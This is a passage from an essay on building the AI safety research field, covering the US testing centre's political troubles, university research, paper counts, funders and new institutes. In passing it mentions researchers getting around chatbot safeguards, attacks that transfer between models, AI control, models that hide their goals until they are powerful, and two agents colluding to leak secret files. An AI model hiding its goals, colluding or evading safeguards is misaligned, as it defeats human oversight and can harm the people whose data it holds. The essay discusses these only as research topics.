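Governments can also turn against their own institutes, or lose interest in them. The original American institute was supposed to assess AI's risks and publish safety benchmarks. When Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, renamed it in June 2025, he said that innovators would "no longer be limited by these standards" (Investing News Network's *Trump Admin Strips "Safety" from AI Oversight Institute in Move to Rebrand*). The centre still tests for dangers such as cyberattacks and chemical weapons, but it must now also guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments" (NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*). That duty fits poorly with the role of a neutral tester that other countries might want to trust.

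The centre then lost two directors in 2026. In April the administration appointed Collin Burns, a respected former Anthropic researcher, and the White House removed him four days later. MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down* cites a Washington Post report that officials had realised Burns used to work for Anthropic. One can reasonably argue that a recent employee of one developer shouldn't run tests on all of them, but a rule about this should apply before someone takes the job. Transformer also attributes the decision partly to the administration's dislike of Anthropic. Burns's successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months, and the head of NIST has been acting director since.

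Transformer also reports that in June the administration stopped the centre from publishing its assessments of models. By November the centre had stopped publishing its research, according to the Associated Press's *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026), although NIST has since released the centre's guidance on how developers should prepare for incidents during training and evaluation. Customers and foreign governments can't learn from this general guidance whether a particular model is dangerous.

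In October the administration planned to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, where they would report to Kratsios and the national cyber director (Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026)). Critics told the Associated Press they feared officials might alter or tone down findings to please the technology industry. Others thought being closer to the president could bring the centre more attention and money.

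The centre would benefit from more attention. It seems to have tested Anthropic's Mythos and Fable only days before the administration imposed export controls on them, but Transformer found that the test results had little influence on the decision. An adviser close to the president might have had more influence, but the public would still have to trust that adviser without seeing the evidence.

A bill from Representative Jay Obernolte would write the centre into law and provide $20 million a year, though he thinks it will eventually need about $100 million. OpenAI has also asked for more money and support for the centre. A law would make the centre harder to abolish and could oblige it to publish its assessments, but it probably wouldn't stop a president from replacing the director.

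A government institute can survive a change of government, as Britain's did. A Conservative government founded it, and the Labour government that followed renamed it, kept its main work and gave it more money. A future government could still treat it differently, because the institute is an office inside a ministry.

Nonprofits could partly make up for the loss of a government institute. If an administration silences its own testers, METR can continue to publish, provided that developers still give it access. But METR can't see classified intelligence or summon a minister. Philanthropists could preserve more of the institute's expertise by keeping money ready to hire government testers who resign or lose their jobs, before developers hire them.

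## What universities add

A tenured professor can criticise a developer, a donor or a government without losing their job. Few people at nonprofits or government institutes have that security. But tenure protects only the professor's own post. Grants usually pay for students and computing power, so a professor who offends every funder may have nobody to run experiments.

Tenure doesn't rule out ties to industry either. Zico Kolter, a professor who studies attacks on AI models, sits on OpenAI's board, according to Carnegie Mellon University's *Kolter Joins New $10M AI Safety Science Program*. His board seat would be a conflict of interest if he audited the company, though other people can check his research.

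MATS now offers researchers outside universities some of a professor's freedom. MATS's *Bridge, Anchor, and Incubation* describes a staff post for independent researchers who want to spend a long time on one line of work, with help from computing and operations teams. However, the post's security depends on MATS's funding.

Supervisors may be the most useful thing universities can offer AI safety, because the field is short of mentors. Thousands of professors already train junior researchers as part of their job. If one of them switches to AI safety, some of their students may follow, and the field gains a supervisor and a working team without anyone founding an organisation. Universities also have experts in other disciplines, such as the economists the Alignment Project funds.

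### From a grant to a graduate

A doctoral student spends years on a few related problems, which is long enough to learn to choose problems as well as solve them. Employers say few applicants can do both. A MATS fellow has only three months, or up to 15 with an extension. But universities train researchers slowly, because an American doctorate in computer science usually takes five or six years and a British one three or four, and departments mostly admit students once a year.

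Suppose a new professor in the United States wins a large grant in spring 2027 and takes two students a year, each of whom graduates in five years.

| Date | Stage |
|---|---|
| Spring 2027 | The professor wins the grant |
| December 2027 | Prospective students apply |
| September 2028 | The first two students start |
| 2029 to 2030 | They publish their first papers |
| September 2032 | The group reaches its full size of ten |
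| Summer 2033 | The first two students graduate |
| Summer 2036 | The total reaches eight graduates |

If each student costs $100,000 a year in pay, tuition and overheads, the group will have cost $3 million by the time anyone graduates, though it will also have produced several years of research. For a funder who expects transformative AI by 2030, that research is the reason to fund the group, because the students will graduate too late to lead teams of their own.

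A professor with ten students can move some of them to a new topic within months and hire a postdoctoral researcher in less than a year. Funders in a hurry should therefore prefer established groups that are willing to change topics.

### Safety's share of AI papers

Judging by conference papers, many academics have already moved into AI safety. *How much of ML research is about AI safety* covers all 55,794 papers accepted since 2019 by ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, the main machine-learning conferences. A language model sorted the papers into four classes by title and abstract. The safety class covers dangers from frontier AI and misalignment. Papers on fairness, or on ordinary reliability and truthfulness, went into other classes.

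| Year | Safety's share | Safety papers | All accepted papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 0.3% | 9 | 2,701 |
| 2021 | 0.7% | 31 | 4,674 |
| 2023 | 1.5% | 101 | 6,619 |
| 2024 | 4.2% | 370 | 8,905 |
| 2025 | 6.1% | 744 | 12,249 |
| 2026, without NeurIPS | 8.3% | 999 | 11,979 |

The number of safety papers grew tenfold in three years, while McAleese estimated that technical staff at safety organisations grew by about 21% a year. Most of the new papers come from outside these organisations. In 2026, 150 of the 954 safety papers with full text available had a link to a known safety organisation, programme or funder. The search probably missed about a tenth of these links, but correcting for that would still leave more than 80% of the papers without one.

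Some of this growth probably reflects a change of label. A researcher who used to study how to fool image classifiers may now study how to get past a chatbot's safeguards, without having thought much about the dangers of advanced AI. Researchers also have more reason to mention safety in their abstracts when the subject is fashionable. The classifier used only titles and abstracts, so it couldn't always identify these cases.

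Older counts give much lower shares. *Still a drop in the bucket*, from the Emerging Technology Observatory at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, reports about 45,000 AI safety articles from 2018 to 2023, or roughly 2% of AI research. The yearly number quadrupled over that period. The observatory found the articles by training a model to identify safety research in a large collection of academic work.

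An earlier study, CSET's *Exploring Clusters of Research in Three Areas of AI Safety*, grouped papers by citation and identified the groups about safety. Those groups contained a little over 15,000 of 1.9 million AI papers, or 0.8%, according to a summary by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute. This method misses safety papers that mostly cite work on other subjects.

ETO defines AI safety research more broadly than the conference study does, counting anything commonly linked to AI safety or security. It still finds a smaller share because it compares safety research with all AI research, including much applied work that never reaches the three conferences. ETO's *AI safety*, a newer set of tables, implies about 56,000 safety articles between 2019 and 2024. The 604 technical staff in McAleese's count would each have had to write about 15 a year to produce that many, so most of the articles must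 come from people he would not count.

| Country | Safety articles, 2019–2024 | Share of all | Growth | Share of highly cited articles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 11,829 | 21% | 66% | 30% |
| China | 6,772 | 12% | 365% | 16% |
| Germany | 2,588 | 5% | 139% | 5% |
| United Kingdom | 2,471 | 4% | 119% | 6% |
| India | 2,327 | 4% | 1,481% | 2% |

Universities and public academies make up eight of the ten most productive organisations, led by Carnegie Mellon and Tsinghua. China's share is higher than ETO reports, because ETO leaves out articles published only in Chinese. The American share fell to 21% from 30% in the previous edition, which covered 2018 to 2023. Moving the period by one year can hardly explain that drop, so ETO probably changed its data or its classifier too.

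### Reviewers, computing power and pay

A doctoral student needs accepted papers to get a job, and conference reviewers tend to like a new method that beats earlier ones on a familiar test. Replications, negative results and arguments about systems that don't exist yet are harder to publish. The topics of the 2,328 safety papers fit this pattern, with 657 papers on interpretability, nine on AI control and only five on model organisms, which are models that researchers deliberately train to misbehave so they can study them.

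This doesn't prove that reviewers reject work on control, because people at safety organisations often publish reports and blog posts and may never submit them to a conference. But a student who needs three conference papers still has a good reason to choose interpretability.

Schmidt Sciences, a foundation started by the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and his wife Wendy, says that university researchers lack the resources to contribute effectively to AI safety. In response, it runs a $10 million programme that supports Kolter, among others. Giving a group of ten students MATS's smaller computing allowance of $8,000 a month each would cost $960,000 a year, about as much as the group's other costs in the example above.

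Academics can still do important work with little money. In 2023 Kolter and his colleagues showed how to get around the safeguards of ChatGPT, Claude and Google's Bard. He is now studying when an attack developed on one model also works on others. When attacks do carry over, a researcher can develop one on a model that anyone may download and then try it on a commercial model. It is harder for academics to study how a behaviour arose during training, because only the developer has the records.

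Developers offer some outside researchers free credits, which pay for experiments on released models but don't give access to those records. Academics can get more by working with a developer's staff. Google DeepMind's researchers appear on 107 of the conference safety papers and led 42 of them, so they worked on teams led by others for the remaining 65. A student on such a team may get better advice and more computing power, but the developer's researchers can influence which questions the student asks.

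Hiring is slow because departments usually advertise professorships once a year and choose among candidates from every branch of computer science. Someone who applies in autumn starts the following autumn at the earliest, and can recruit students only after that. A visiting post or a research semester avoids most of this delay.

Graduates can also earn far more at developers than at universities. Kidd's estimate of $350,000 a year for a junior engineer is several times what a postdoctoral researcher earns. A graduate who joins a developer's safety team still works on safety, but no longer independently, and can't supervise the next group of doctoral students. Higher university pay would help a little, but joint posts would help more if they let researchers supervise some students while working at a nonprofit.

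### Open Philanthropy's 2025 call

In early 2025 Open Philanthropy invited proposals in 21 areas of technical safety research and expected to spend about $40 million over five months. It encouraged people who had "barely thought about" these topics to apply. The first step was a 300-word expression of interest. Open Philanthropy aimed to answer it within two weeks and to decide on the full proposal roughly two months after the application.

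The call addressed several of the obstacles. Grants ranged from $50,000 to $5 million and could pay for commercial models, rented processors and human data. New professors and people still looking for a faculty job could ask for funding to start a laboratory. A candidate who brings money is easier for a department to hire and can recruit students as soon as the job starts.

As in 2023, Open Philanthropy held new organisations to a higher standard, so a professor proposing a single project could get a grant more easily than a founder could. Project Tailwind has since opened a separate funding call for founders.

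The call was partly an experiment to gauge demand for safety funding. Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, doesn't seem to have published the result. The rise in its overall safety commitments that year doesn't show how many academics changed subject.

A later grant, which may or may not have come from this call, is a good example of what the funder wanted. USC Viterbi's *USC Engineers Offer Solutions to Stop Unsafe AI Behaviors* (2026) reports that Coefficient Giving gave $400,000 to three professors with backgrounds in automation, optimisation and reinforcement learning to develop mathematical guardrails against misaligned behaviour. At $100,000 per student per year, the grant would fund one student for four years. That is enough for the professors to start working on the subject, but they will need more money to continue.

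### Cryptographers at RESI

The Institute for Responsible Superintelligence (RESI), founded in August 2026, aims to do for AI safety what cryptography did for secret messages. Its founders include the cryptographers Shafi Goldwasser and Vinod Vaikuntanathan. Goldwasser won the Turing Award, computing's highest prize, and co-invented zero-knowledge proofs, which convince someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Adam Kalai, who left OpenAI's safety staff to start the institute, was once an assistant professor (SCAI, *Adam KALAI*, 2025).

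RESI describes early encryption as a cycle in which people broke a scheme, patched it and broke it again. Cryptographers escaped from this by first defining what "secure" meant. In one standard definition, an attacker chooses two messages, receives an encrypted copy of one of them, and has to guess which it is. The scheme is secure if every attacker with realistic computing power satisfies

probability of a correct guess ≤ 1/2 + ε

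where ε is negligibly small. Cryptographers then prove that anyone who could do better could also solve a mathematical problem that experts believe is too hard. The proof covers attacks nobody has thought of yet, which no amount of testing can do.

RESI hopes to find comparable definitions and mechanisms for AI. One possible topic is verification, for which cryptography already has methods that let a weak computer check the work of a much stronger, untrusted one. Another is whether guarantees survive when systems are combined. For example, if one AI agent is allowed to read secret files but not send messages, and another is allowed to send messages but not read the files, neither can leak the files alone, but they can together.

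"The AI does no serious harm" is harder to prove than "the attacker can't guess the message" because it isn't a precise statement. A checker can confirm that a program meets a specification, but someone still has to write a specification that leaves out nothing important. Engineers also design an encryption scheme step by step, whereas training produces a neural network that nobody fully understands. RESI might still be useful if it proved that some kinds of guarantee are impossible, because developers could then stop relying on them.

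RESI has not yet produced a definition or mechanism of this kind. It plans working groups that include economists, lawyers and visitors from developers, but it says it will choose their topics and leaders "soon". It intends to use AI agents to suggest ideas and check proofs, which may speed up theoretical work. It also promises to protect junior researchers' credit while sharing ideas early, though this will be hard if a student's next employer counts only published papers.

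### A semester for mathematicians

In July 2026, just after winning the Fields Medal, Jacob Tsimerman said he would leave the University of Toronto for OpenAI. BetaKit's *U of T professor Jacob Tsimerman, who won math’s highest prize* reports that he then thought a machine-learning laboratory was the best place to work on safety. By September he had instead founded the Mathematical AI Safety Institute (MAISI) with Andrew Critch of the Center for Human-Compatible AI, according to Jackson in *Ich habe Angst um unsere Sicherheit*. MAISI will work with OpenAI and other developers.

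MAISI plans to bring up to 30 mathematics professors to the San Francisco Bay Area for a semester to learn from people who build advanced models (Hemmadi, 2026, *Fields-winning Canadian math researcher launches AI safety institute*). The goal is to find reliable ways to measure AI's risks. The first semester begins in January 2027. MAISI is looking for more donors to add to Coefficient Giving's initial $10 million.

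There is some evidence that mathematicians are interested in AI safety. The University of Sydney held a six-week programme on the subject in late 2025, and the Sydney Mathematical Research Institute's *Focus Period, ‘Mathematical Science of AI Safety’* says that many mathematicians want to contribute. Tsimerman may bring in more. He told Understanding AI, in *Mathematicians are grappling with the possibility that AI might eclipse them*, that he was using the publicity from his prize to direct people into AI safety.

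He also expects AI to become much better than people at what professional mathematicians do. If that happens soon, the visitors will mainly be useful for deciding what is worth proving. Many of the mathematicians interviewed for the same article were more optimistic about their own work, so they may see less reason to switch fields.

MAISI will publish without waiting for academic peer review, according to Be Giant's *Canada’s star mathematician races to help establish safe superintelligence*. That suits tenured professors, whose jobs don't depend on a few more journal papers. But mathematicians new to AI are likely to make mistakes about it, so someone should check their results before other people build on them.

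MAISI's success depends mainly on what the visitors do after they go home. If ten of the 30 keep working on safety and each persuades two students to join them, MAISI will have added 30 people to the field. If they all return to their old subjects, the event will have added no one, despite its high cost. MAISI could find out by asking them a year later.

### A separate field or ordinary computer science?

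AI safety could follow the example of computer security, which has become a normal part of computer science with its own courses, conferences and professors. The conference figures suggest that it is already moving in this direction. Students who will build AI systems would then routinely learn about safety. *How much of ML research is about AI safety* concludes that funders should try to improve the quality and relevance of work by people already interested, and not only increase their number.

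The case for a separate field is that academic rewards may lead researchers to the wrong problems. In computer security, attackers soon expose a weak defence, but an AI model that hides its goals might pass every test until it is powerful enough to do serious harm. Researchers could therefore spend years improving scores on tests that miss the danger. Redwood Research was able to develop AI control without worrying much about conference reviewers. A field with its own employers can protect such work, though it can also protect ideas that outsiders would have shown to be wrong.

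Some people think both sides focus too much on the models. AI as Normal Technology's *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* argues that alignment is only one of many defences and that society's resilience should be central. On this view, a hospital or a court needs experts who understand both AI and its own work. The writers nevertheless decided to start a nonprofit, STABL, to study the subject.

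If AI safety should be an ordinary part of computer science, donors should mainly pay for professorships, students and computing power. A new nonprofit would then have to offer something universities lack, such as a permanent team of engineers or access to unreleased models. If AI safety should be a separate field, it needs institutes with their own long-term posts and standards for good work.

The case for new organisations may depend on the topic. Academics already publish hundreds of papers on interpretability, so a donor should ask a new nonprofit in that area why a university group couldn't do the same work. The case is stronger in AI control, where academics publish very little. Even there, a founder should first ask whether a professor with ten students would be willing to switch to the topic.
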